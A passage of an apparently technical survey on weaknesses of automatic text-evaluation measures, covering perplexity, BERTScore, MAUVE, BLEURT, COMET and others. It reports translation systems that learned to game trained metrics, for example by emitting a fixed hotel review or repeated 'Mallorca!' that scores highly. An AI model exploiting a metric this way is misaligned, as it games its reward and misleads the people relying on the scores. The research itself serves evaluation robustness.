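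Repetition alone can improve a text's score on many of these measures. Suppose "The drug reduces pain" has a perplexity of 10. If the sentence is repeated and each token of the second copy has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text drops to 3.3, although the second copy adds nothing. He and colleagues repeated the last four tokens of human texts 10, 20 or 30 times, and the score from GPT-2 improved from −21.8 to −15.5, −10.7 and −8.1 respectively. The probabilities rose with each copy because every repeat is further evidence that another will follow. The score from RoBERTa also improved, so the problem isn't limited to models that process text from left to right.

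BARTScore failed too, although it takes a source or reference into account. With 30 repeats, the precision form rose from −2.72 to −1.45 on summaries. The faithfulness form fell slightly from −1.38 to −1.49 after 10 repeats, but rose to −1.09 after 30. The recall form hardly changed, since it computes the probability of the reference, which stays the same. It should have fallen, because the repeats make the summary worse. A translation system that Yan and colleagues trained to raise BARTScore also ended up repeating simple words, so training can exploit the same weakness without a researcher designing the input.

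### Evaluators built on the same model as the generator

A generator usually picks tokens that its own model considers probable, so an evaluator based on that model will tend to give the result a high score. He and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, had them continue some prompts, and scored the continuations with the original models. The scores are again negated perplexities:

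| Evaluator | Text by GPT-2 small | Text by GPT-2 medium | Text by GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −21.1 | −24.4 | −24.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | −23.2 | −17.5 | −19.1 |
| GPT-2 large | −22.9 | −18.6 | −15.0 |
| OPT-2.7B | −24.2 | −19.1 | −17.2 |

Each GPT-2 evaluator gave the best score to the generator built on that same model. OPT, a model from another family, ranked the largest generator first, as expected from that generator's size.

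The same bias appeared in summarisation. He and colleagues built four evaluators that work like the faithfulness form of BARTScore, two on BART and two on T5, another model that turns an input text into an output text. Each evaluator gave its highest score to the summaries written by its own model. Nobody asked people which summaries were best, but the four sets can't all be the best. The bias was weaker in a form of BARTScore that uses a reference.

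Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, repeated the comparison with 20 evaluators, including versions of BARTScore and GPTScore, on 500 articles from each of two news datasets. They found the same bias, which was again stronger without a reference and was strongest when the evaluator and generator matched in size and fine-tuning. Some evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a similar bias in language-model judges and attributes it to treating per-token likelihood as quality.

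He et al. advise against comparing systems with a measure built on the same model as one of them. If this is unavoidable, they recommend adding a reference-based measure.

### Diversity counts

A common safeguard is to report a diversity measure alongside perplexity, such as the share of 4-grams in a text that are repeats. This measure detects the flawed text in both of He and colleagues' tests. The share was much higher for the random phrases than for human text, and it rose from 0.01 to 0.38 after 30 repeated endings.

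Another measure is unigram entropy, −Σ *f*(*w*) log *f*(*w*), where *f*(*w*) is the share of the text's tokens that are *w*. It is low when a text keeps repeating a few words. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), diffusion-model researchers began to report it because very repetitive text was getting competitive perplexities. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity, entropy and repeated 4-grams, and for one of its models excludes results with an entropy below 5 from the ranking.

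Neither perplexity nor entropy is enough by itself. *UNIFUSION* (2026) describes one system whose text had collapsed into repetition, with a perplexity of 60 and an entropy of 5.01, and another whose text looked like noise, with a perplexity of 494 and an entropy of 5.51.

Worthless text can also score well on both perplexity and entropy. Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training. One strings together common five-token phrases, much like He and colleagues' test. Another lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Under GPT-2 large, the repeated list had a perplexity of 19.6 and an entropy of 5.93, while real web text had 17.1 and 5.48. A 1.3-billion-parameter diffusion model scored 20.7 and 5.32, worse than the list on both measures.

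A count of repeated 4-grams would catch the list once it started again, but no count made within single texts can catch a generator that produces the same good text every time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that for any two scores averaged over texts, such as log-perplexity and entropy, a generator with at most two outputs can reach the best possible trade-off. If every possible text is a point on a plot with one score on each axis, a generator's result is a weighted average of the points for its texts. The best results lie on the boundary of the region that these averages cover, and any point on a straight part of that boundary is a weighted average of the points for the two texts at its ends.

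*Open CDLM* (2026) shows that averages can also hide a mixture of two kinds of bad text. It combined 205 repetitive texts, whose entropy was too low, with 307 texts whose entropy was too high, made by stitching together unrelated passages. The mixture's perplexity was 25.3% lower than the reference texts', but its average entropy differed by only 0.11%. Catching this requires a measure that compares whole collections of texts. Franca and Tong's list of tokens scored 0.004 on one such measure, MAUVE, on which real text scores 1.

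### Newer scorers

Many of these results, including most from 2026, use GPT-2 large as the scoring model. *Look It Up* (2026) used a current model, Gemma 4 31B, to score texts written by Llama 2 7B with and without a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated. The median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it. The watermark steers the generator away from its most probable tokens, so perplexity would rise even if readers noticed no difference. *Look It Up* reports the figures "only because it is customary" and describes its other quality measures as more reliable.

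That experiment didn't include random phrases or repeated endings. A newer scorer might penalise random phrases more heavily, since it can make better use of distant context. It may help less with repetition, because once a text has repeated itself 20 times, another repeat is the most likely continuation.

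## Measures that compare embeddings of texts or of whole collections

Embedding measures compare embedding vectors instead of words, so they give partial credit when a candidate has "medicine" where the reference has "drug". Word-overlap measures give no credit for such near matches. BERTScore, MoverScore and MAUVE are all unsupervised embedding measures. The first two compare a candidate with its reference, while MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

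### BERTScore and MoverScore

Older embedding methods gave each word one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Like RoBERTa, it was trained to predict hidden words from their context, so words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors.

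Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, turned these vectors into a quality measure. They were responding to cases like the reference "people like foreign cars", where BLEU and METEOR give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore works as follows:

1. A model such as BERT or RoBERTa splits both texts into tokens and computes a vector for each token.
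2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token. This is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. Each token keeps only its highest similarity to any token in the other text. This is greedy matching, and several tokens may share a partner.
4. Precision is the average of these values over the candidate's tokens, and recall is the average over the reference's tokens.

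With *k* reference tokens *x*ᵢ and *m* candidate tokens *y*ⱼ,

*P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*R* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "it does not hurt" and the candidate is "it does hurt", with these (invented) similarities:

| Candidate | it | does | not | hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| does | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
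| hurt | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Identical words score a little below 1 because their contexts differ. The highest values in the rows are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so precision is 0.90. The highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.85, so recall is 0.84, and *F*1 is 0.87. Nothing in the candidate corresponds to "not", but greedy matching still pairs it with "does" at 0.65. The correct paraphrase "it is painless" shares only one word with the reference, so its best matches could quite possibly average less than 0.87, which would give it a lower score than the candidate.

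An optional step gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is the negative natural log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word found in one sentence out of ten gets a weight of 2.3, and a word found in one out of a thousand gets 6.9. This helps with names and technical terms, but it further reduces the already small penalty for a missing "not", because "not" is common.

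Raw scores also tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed a baseline *b*, the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences, and rescaled each score to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.6, the 0.87 above would become 0.67. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of systems.

Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, replaced greedy matching with optimal matching. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its words or bigrams, and the program looks for the cheapest way to move the candidate's weight onto the reference:

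minimise Σ *F*ᵢⱼ · *C*ᵢⱼ

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of candidate word *i* and reference word *j*, and *F*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from one to the other. All of the candidate's weight must be moved, and each reference word must receive exactly its share. A lower total weighted distance means a better score.

In the example, with equal weights, each candidate word starts with a weight of 1/3 and each reference word must receive 1/4. The solution with the smallest total distance moves 1/4 from each candidate word to its match in the reference and the remaining 1/12 to "not". Unlike greedy matching, this method penalizes a candidate for repeating one good word many times, because the matching reference word can receive only its own share. But the missing "not" still adds no more to the total than any other missing word at the same distance and weight.

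### Why negations, names and numbers cost little

"Reduces" and "increases" both fit the gap in "the drug ___ pain". Most pairs of opposites can fill the same gaps, as can most personal names and most numbers, so a model that learns from context is likely to give them similar vectors. BERT also has trouble with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which BERT filled in the category a thing belongs to, and predicted the same category when "not" was added to the sentence. In earlier tests of quality measures, including BERTScore, scores fell when sentences were damaged in other ways but stayed relatively high when they were negated.

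The effect also appears in real translation errors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations that distorted the sentiment of the source. For Arabic and Spanish sources, translations with critical sentiment errors averaged only 8 BERTScore points below translations with no sentiment error. All three measures in the paper's title did separate out complete nonsense.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, studied when BERTScore fails. One of their datasets has German sentences with two good English translations and one or two bad ones. With one good translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the other above every bad one 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore made no mistakes on ambiguous words, where an error usually produces an obviously different word, but was right only 42.9% of the time on function words. For example, if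 the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", then "You're crazy, right?" is correct and "You're crazy, or?" is not. The dataset is small, so the figures for single categories are rough.

On a second dataset, BERTScore's accuracy depended heavily on how closely the candidate resembled the reference. The dataset pairs each faulty machine translation with a post-edit, which is the same translation after a person corrected it, and with an independent human translation. When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore ranked the post-edit above the faulty version in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. Hanna and Bojar then used the post-edit as the reference and tested whether BERTScore ranked the independent translation above the faulty one. Accuracy fell to 73% for untranslated words and to between 44% and 50% for the other six types of error, which is no better than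 guessing. BLEU's accuracy stayed below 13% for every type.

BERTScore seems to be more sensitive to style than to correctness. In essays by learners of English, sentences with five errors scored 0.81 on average against their corrected versions, while pairs of correct translations in the post-editing dataset scored only 0.59 against each other. BERTScore did give lower average scores to essay sentences with more errors. Hanna and Bojar suggest that it is better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Callison-Burch and colleagues advised for BLEU.

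### MENLI: adding an entailment check

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tests negation, names and numbers separately, which Hanna and Bojar did not do, and its test is deliberately hard. Each item consists of a reference, a correct paraphrase and a copy of the reference with one error. A measure passes if it scores the paraphrase higher than the copy with the error. In one item, the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase is "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the copy with the error is "Emerging economies won't remain weak". In another, the reference contains "$100 billion", which becomes "one hundred billion dollars" in the paraphrase and "$814 billion" in the copy with the error.

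Nine kinds of damage affect the meaning: added or missing words, wrong nouns, verbs or adjectives, negation, and changed numbers, pronouns or names. Three others affect fluency. These are the results for translation, along with each measure's correlation with human ratings of single translations at WMT:

| Measure | Accuracy, all damage | Accuracy, meaning only | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
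| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.38 |
| ROUGE | 34.3% | 28.7% | 0.43 |
| MoverScore | 48.3% | 46.9% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| BARTScore (F) | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.59 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.45 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.44 |

BLEU and ROUGE were less accurate than guessing, which would get 50%, because the damaged copy shares nearly all its words with the reference. MoverScore scored below BERTScore despite its optimal matching. Most existing measures were especially inaccurate on changed names, numbers and pronouns, with accuracies between about 29% and 70%.

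These figures depend heavily on the design of the test. Chen and Eger point out that recent measures mostly scored over 95% when they only had to rank a translation above a damaged copy of itself, which has no advantage in wording. Their own test gives the damaged text the largest possible advantage in wording. The 65.3% is therefore more relevant to a system that has learned to copy the reference's usual wording, or to a cheat who changes one number, and doesn't estimate how often BERTScore is right on ordinary translations.

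The last two rows show the measures that Chen and Eger propose. These measures use entailment models, which estimate the probability that one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For translation, the score is the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, since a good translation and the reference should each follow from the other. "Emerging economies won't remain weak" contradicts the reference and should score near 0, however similar the words are.

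Chen and Eger argue that better matching of word vectors is not worth pursuing, because similarity is the wrong thing to measure. Their test of MoverScore offers some support for this. The version they used compares word vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned on entailment data, yet it still scored below chance. The entailment measures, however, mostly performed at chance on fluency errors, presumably because "He like dogs" implies the same things as "He likes dogs". They also agreed less with human ratings than BERTScore did.

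Combining the two kinds of measure worked better. Chen and Eger rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average:

combined score = *w* · entailment + (1 − *w*) · existing measure

With *w* = 0.2, MoverScore's accuracy rose from 48% to 66% and its correlation with ratings from 0.57 to 0.61. BERTScore's accuracy improved by about 24%, to roughly 81%, and its correlation by about 4%. Across all experiments, weights of 0.2 to 0.3 gave the best balance.

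### Truncated summaries

He and colleagues found a different weakness by cutting words off the end of human summaries. The more they removed, the higher BERTScore's precision rose. Recall fell, but the two changes cancelled out, so *F*1 did not fall as it should have. They suspect that different summaries of an article usually begin with the same main facts and differ more towards the end, so cutting off the end would remove the words that match the reference least.

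For example, suppose the first half of a summary has an average match of 0.9 and the second half 0.7, so that precision is 0.8, and suppose recall is also 0.8. Deleting the second half raises precision to 0.9. Reference words that had their best match in the deleted half now pair with the next best word, which might lower recall only to 0.72. In that case, *F*1 stays at exactly 0.8.

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed this test, because He and colleagues used their F-measures. The precision, F and faithfulness forms of BARTScore failed too. All measures passed on single-sentence news translations, where the candidate and reference were so similar that any missing words were easy to detect.

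He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and *F*1 together, or giving recall more weight. But a very long candidate can inflate recall. When they submitted the whole article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33, because a long article contains a good match for almost every word of the reference. Precision fell from 0.18 to −0.18 and *F*1 from 0.22 to 0.07. A length check would catch the copied article, and reporting all three numbers would reveal both this problem and the opposite one, in which a short candidate inflates precision.

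### MAUVE

Stories and other open-ended texts have no single right answer, so comparing each one with a reference makes little sense. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the distribution of generated texts, *Q*, with the distribution of human texts, *P*. It distinguishes two errors a generator can make: producing texts that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and failing to produce some of the texts that people do write.

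Nobody can list the probability of every possible text, so the program works from samples, usually thousands of human texts and thousands of machine texts. It feeds each text to a language model, by default GPT-2 large, and uses the vector for the last token as the embedding of the whole text. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the vectors into groups of similar texts. *P* becomes the percentage of the human texts that fall in each cluster, and *Q* the percentage of the machine texts.

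The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the KL in the earlier formula for a generator's perplexity, is infinite if one list has a zero where the other does not, so Pillutla and colleagues compare both lists with a mixture of the two:

*R*λ = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point on a curve, with the coordinates

exp(−*c* · KL(*Q* ‖ *R*λ)) and exp(−*c* · KL(*P* ‖ *R*λ))

where *c* is a scaling constant, usually 5. The first coordinate falls if the generator writes unlikely texts, and the second falls if it misses likely ones. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

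Suppose there are only two clusters and human texts are split evenly between them. If the machine's texts are also split evenly, both coordinates are 1. If 90% of the machine's texts are in one cluster, the point for λ = 0.5 is (0.56, 0.65). If all of them are, the point is (0.24, 0.49). MAUVE therefore gives a lower score to a generator that produces the same good text every time, even though that generator can score very well on perplexity.

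The clusters keep only part of the information in the texts. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that a text's cluster explained only around 20% of the variation in some of its attributes, even with large embedding models and more clusters. An error changes the score only if it moves a text to another cluster.

### Errors in different positions

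MAUVE takes its embedding from the last token, so He and colleagues suspected that it might miss errors far from the end. They replaced ten consecutive tokens at the start, middle or end of Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, using either random tokens or the same tokens in a random order. They then scored the paragraphs with embeddings from three models. One of these, ELECTRA, reads the text in both directions, like RoBERTa.

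| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens, start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens, middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens, end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

Adding ten random tokens to the start of every text in the collection lowered the MAUVE score by only 1.3% with GPT-2, the default model, but by 96.1% with RoBERTa. Adding them to the end lowered it by more than 96% with every model.

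He and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. They plotted the attention of GPT-2 and RoBERTa on two randomly chosen paragraphs. GPT-2 mostly attended to the tokens just before the current one, while RoBERTa attended heavily to certain tokens wherever they were in the text. If this pattern holds generally, GPT-2's vector for the last token mainly represents the end of the paragraph. The explanation fits the scores, though two paragraphs are not much evidence and attention patterns alone don't prove what a vector contains. It would also account for the GPT-2 version's failure on the truncation test, where its score fell sharply at the first cut and then barely changed as more text was removed.

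Pillutla and colleagues had reported that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of embedding. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier work used ordinary model output, in which flaws are rarely confined to the start of a text. He and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with human judgements. With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE's scores for different generators had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of how human-like the texts were. The correlation was 0.98 with ELECTRA and 0.93 with RoBERTa, so this comparison did not reveal the problem with GPT-2.

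MAUVE can also miss changes in sentence order when it uses RoBERTa embeddings. He et al. swapped random pairs of sentences within Wikipedia paragraphs, leaving the last sentence in place. In one scrambled paragraph, the German invasion of Norway comes after the arrests and prison term it led to. MAUVE failed this test with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although its score fell sharply when they swapped units smaller than sentences. On summaries, BERTScore passed, but one recall form of BARTScore failed.

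ELECTRA was the only one of the three models to pass all the tests. He et al. attribute this to its training to detect words that another model had replaced. But they think it needs calibration, because it penalises missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than other measures do. Random tokens seem to cause a similar problem. In the table, damaging about 4% of each text with them took the score almost to zero, which leaves little room to register anything worse.

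## Measures trained on human quality ratings

A supervised measure learns its formula from texts that people have rated, whereas BLEU, BARTScore and BERTScore use formulas that researchers chose in advance. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are among the best-known supervised measures. All three come from machine translation, where the yearly WMT campaigns have produced a large public collection of ratings.

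Suppose annotators gave a translation 70 out of 100. The training program feeds the translation to the measure, compares the predicted score with 70, and adjusts the measure's parameters to reduce the error. Over all the rated translations, it typically minimises

Σ (*f*(source, candidate, reference) − human rating)²

where *f* is the measure's prediction. In principle, such a measure can learn that a missing "not" matters more than a missing "the". It can also learn any accidental feature of highly rated translations, and nothing in this sum controls the score of a text unlike those in the training data.

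### How BLEURT, COMET and MetricX work

All three start from a language model already trained on ordinary text. The model turns the input into a vector *v*, and a regression head, a small layer added on top, turns the vector into a number. The simplest head computes *w* · *v* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are fitted to the human ratings.

The measures differ in which texts the language model receives and whether it processes them together. BLEURT gives BERT the candidate and the reference together, so the embedding of each word can depend on both texts. COMET gives the source, candidate and reference separately to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, which produces one vector for each. COMET's head then computes the score from the three vectors. COMETKiwi processes two texts together, as BLEURT does, but uses the source instead of the reference.

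Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built MetricX-25, Google's entry for WMT25, from Gemma 3 12B (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). Gemma normally predicts each token from the ones before it. They converted it into an encoder, averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and added a regression head. The input is plain text containing the source, the reference if there is one, and the candidate, each labelled with its language.

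The training data differ too. BLEURT first learns to predict scores such as BLEU and BERTScore for synthetic sentence pairs, and then learns from human ratings. MetricX-25 learns from two kinds of human rating. Direct assessments are overall scores from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-experts, and cover nearly 50 language pairs. The other scores are based on errors marked by professional translators and cover only seven pairs. A label in the input indicates which kind of score to predict, and with it a single model did about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone.

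Juraska and colleagues also add some synthetic bad translations, because real systems seldom produce certain errors, such as fluent but unrelated text, missing or added content, and missing punctuation. The added examples are meant to control the scores of texts that the ratings do not cover, but they work only for errors that the developers think of.

MetricX-25 works with or without a reference because its training included both kinds of example. On Japanese–Chinese translations from WMT24, its segment-level accuracy was 57.7% with a reference and 56.7% without. One likely reason for the small difference is that the professional annotators had not seen a reference.

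### Standing at WMT25

These are the average agreements with human ratings on the 14 language pairs that had references at WMT25:

| Measure | Trained on ratings? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25, reference version | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | Yes | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | Yes | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| chrF | No | 0.789 | 0.554 |
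| BLEU | No | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |

The trained measures did worse than BLEU at both levels, reversing the pattern of recent years. BLEURT was not in the ranking. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to explain it. They note that the source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were as long as paragraphs, and the campaign covered many more language pairs than before. Trained measures tend to do badly on subjects and languages missing from their training data.

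Tuning explains part of the result. Leaving out the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on automatic measures raised COMET's agreement to 0.77, level with BLEU but still below chrF, at 0.786. It also raised the agreement of the main version of MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any measure used in its training.

Matching measures can't be used on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai. On these pairs, MetricX-25 reached 0.514 at the segment level, close to the best result of 0.528, but only 0.583 at the system level, compared with 0.725 for GPT-4.1. In a separate test on 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages, chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry. Most measures had correlations with human ratings below 0.4, and correlations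 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa were around 0.1.

Another test, GAMBIT+, checked for gender bias using source texts that mention a person's occupation but not their gender. Each source has two translations that differ only in grammatical gender, so an unbiased measure would score them about equally. A rescaled version of COMET showed an average gap of over 70% after normalisation, while some other trained measures stayed below 4%. A measure that uses no human ratings had the largest gap, over 100%, so ratings can't be the only cause.

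### Training translation systems against each measure

Agreement figures describe how a measure treats ordinary translations. Yan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a system learns to raise the score. They used minimum risk training, in the practical form that considers only a set *S* of 12 candidates. For one source *x* with reference *y*, the program computes

risk = Σ *p̃*(*ŷ*) · Δ(*ŷ*, *y*)

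*p̃*(*ŷ*) = *P*(*ŷ* | *x*) / Σ *P*(*y*′ | *x*)

where both sums run over *S*. The second line rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose *S* has only two candidates, a correct translation with probability 0.3 and an irrelevant hotel review with probability 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If the measure scores them 0.7 and 0.9, and the loss is 1 minus the score, the risk is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. Making the two equally probable lowers the risk to 0.2, and always producing the review lowers it to 0.1. Training therefore favours the review until the measure's score for it drops or the system produces nothing else.

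Yan and colleagues first trained ordinary translation systems between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then trained each system further against one measure at a time and kept the version that scored highest on that measure. These are the changes for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Trained against | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
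|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |

The system trained against BLEURT stopped translating. It produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and the same text with one letter capitalised for another 386, which together make up 36% of the output. The text praises a hotel's location and helpful staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit".

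Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly whatever the reference. The translation scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Having a correct answer to compare with did not protect BLEURT.

The damage depended on the direction of translation. BLEU also fell by 97% in translation from English into Chinese and by 51% from English into Finnish. In translation into English, training against BLEURT lowered BLEU by only 1% to 7%, and COMET rose in all three cases.

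Neither COMET nor UniTE, another trained measure built on XLM-RoBERTa, collapsed in any translation direction. Yan and colleagues suggest these two may be more robust. The falls in BLEU could mean that the systems kept the meaning but chose different words, although nobody rated the outputs to check. The amount of training also differed a lot. On English–German, BLEURT reached its highest score after 5,750 steps and COMET after 550, so the COMET system had far fewer steps in which to learn to exploit a flaw.

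### BARTScore's repeated words

BARTScore is not trained on ratings, but it failed in the same experiment. The German–English system produced strings that repeated "Mallorca!" many times, and gave one such string for 141 different sources. Its BARTScore improved by 39% while its BLEU fell by 99.7%. Training to improve BARTScore lowered all the other measures on every language pair, though only by 1% to 8% for Finnish–English.

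Yan and colleagues also tried BARTScore's recall form, which produced universal suffixes. These endings can follow a correct translation without lowering its score, and the result is harder to notice than a string of "Mallorca!" because it begins correctly.

### Two proposed causes and a remedy

One proposed cause is the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly identical wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A system trained on them can easily produce one for an unrelated source, and a high score then reinforces that output. This explains why the system produced a hotel review, but not why BLEURT scored it highly. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data are skewed in a similar way, but they did not retrain it on other data to test this.

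BARTScore's weakness has been attributed to its method, since scoring text by probability favours simple repeated words. Changing the training data would not remove this weakness.

Their remedy is to add information about individual words, in one of two ways. The first mixes the risk with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for giving a high probability to each word of the reference:

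loss = λ · risk loss + (1 − λ) · word-by-word loss

In the English–German experiment with BLEURT, λ = 0.4 or 0.6 worked best. The unsupervised measures stayed stable and the supervised ones improved. A hotel review can still score well on BLEURT, but its words match most references poorly.

Training against BLEURT combined with a second measure also worked. With BERTScore added, the system kept most of its performance on the word-level measures and improved on COMET and UniTE. With COMET added instead, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%. To check for universal translations, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the output sentences, which is low if the same sentence keeps recurring. Training against BLEURT alone gave an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. Both combinations raised it to 11.55, which matches the human references and is the highest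 possible value for 3,003 sentences.

The main limitation is that all the evidence of recovery comes from other automatic measures. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment would not reveal a flaw shared by all the measures.

### Better translations from the same reward

Training against BLEURT does not always end in nonsense. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used it to train systems that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source, their program generates ten candidates and finds the ones with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores. It then reduces

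max(0, *m* − *s*(best) + *s*(worst))

where *s* is the translation system's own score for a candidate and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero once the system prefers the best candidate to the worst by at least *m*.

BLEURT scores rose by between 11% and 80%. BLEU fell for three of the four languages, with the largest drop for Japanese, from 28.8 to 20.8. To find out which measure was right, Shu and colleagues picked 40 outputs on which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and BLEU had dropped by at least 3%. They judged 25 to be better than the original system's translation, 10 to be about as good and 5 to be worse. In one improved output, "modern scientific breakthroughs" became "the latest scientific breakthroughs"; the reference translation used "recent".

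The researchers made these judgements themselves, and they don't report doing so blind. They also paid crowdworkers to compare translations without knowing which system had produced them:

| Criterion | BLEURT-trained better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the content | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Adequacy | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |

There were at most 150 comparisons, so the lead in coverage amounts to about nine translations and the lead in adequacy to about three. For Japanese, where BLEU fell furthest, the workers preferred the original system on adequacy. These results are good evidence that the output was not nonsense, but only weak evidence that it was better.

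The two experiments are compatible because Shu and colleagues translated only into English, where Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse. Neither result justifies assuming BLEURT is a safe reward for a new language.

Shu and colleagues wrote two candidate texts that differed only in a basketball player's surname, which was wrong in at least one of them. BLEURT gave the two texts very different scores, and Shu and colleagues concluded that rare words can produce unexpected scores.

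### Minimum Bayes risk decoding and wrong numbers

Names and numbers are also a problem for COMET, as minimum Bayes risk decoding has shown. This method needs no further training of the translation system. From a set of sampled translations, it outputs

*ŷ* = argmax Σ *u*(*h*, *r*)

where *u* is the quality measure, *h* is the candidate, and the sum runs over the other samples *r*. The idea is that a translation that agrees well with many plausible translations is probably good. The method is slow, because 100 samples require 9,900 comparisons for each source, whereas a system trained by minimum risk training translates at its normal speed.

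The choice depends on how much the measure penalises each kind of difference. Suppose a source mentions 48 euros and the system samples four translations. Three have the right amount but differ in wording, so they score 0.8 against each other. The fourth has 84 euros, but its wording is a compromise between the other three, so it would score 0.9 against each if the amount were right. If the measure deducts 0.05 for the wrong amount, the fourth translation averages 0.85 and each of the others 0.82, so the system outputs the wrong amount. If it deducts 0.3, the averages are 0.60 and 0.73, and the system outputs a correct translation.

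Counting wrong numbers in translations selected by a quality measure gives an indication of how insensitive the measure is to those errors. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) applied this test to COMET for English–German and German–English and found that COMET is not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. One possible reason is that COMET compresses each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, and changing one digit may change that vector very little.

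Amrhein and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by training COMET on additional synthetic examples, but found it hard to remove completely.

This method doesn't require a researcher to choose which errors to insert, as tests that alter a few words of a good translation do. It also puts much less pressure on the measure than minimum risk training does, because the system can only output a translation it has already sampled. A universal translation is therefore unlikely to appear unless the system was already producing it. But the method finds errors that a real system makes, and a reader is less likely to notice a wrong amount in a fluent sentence than an unrelated hotel review.

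### Copied, empty and wrong-language translations

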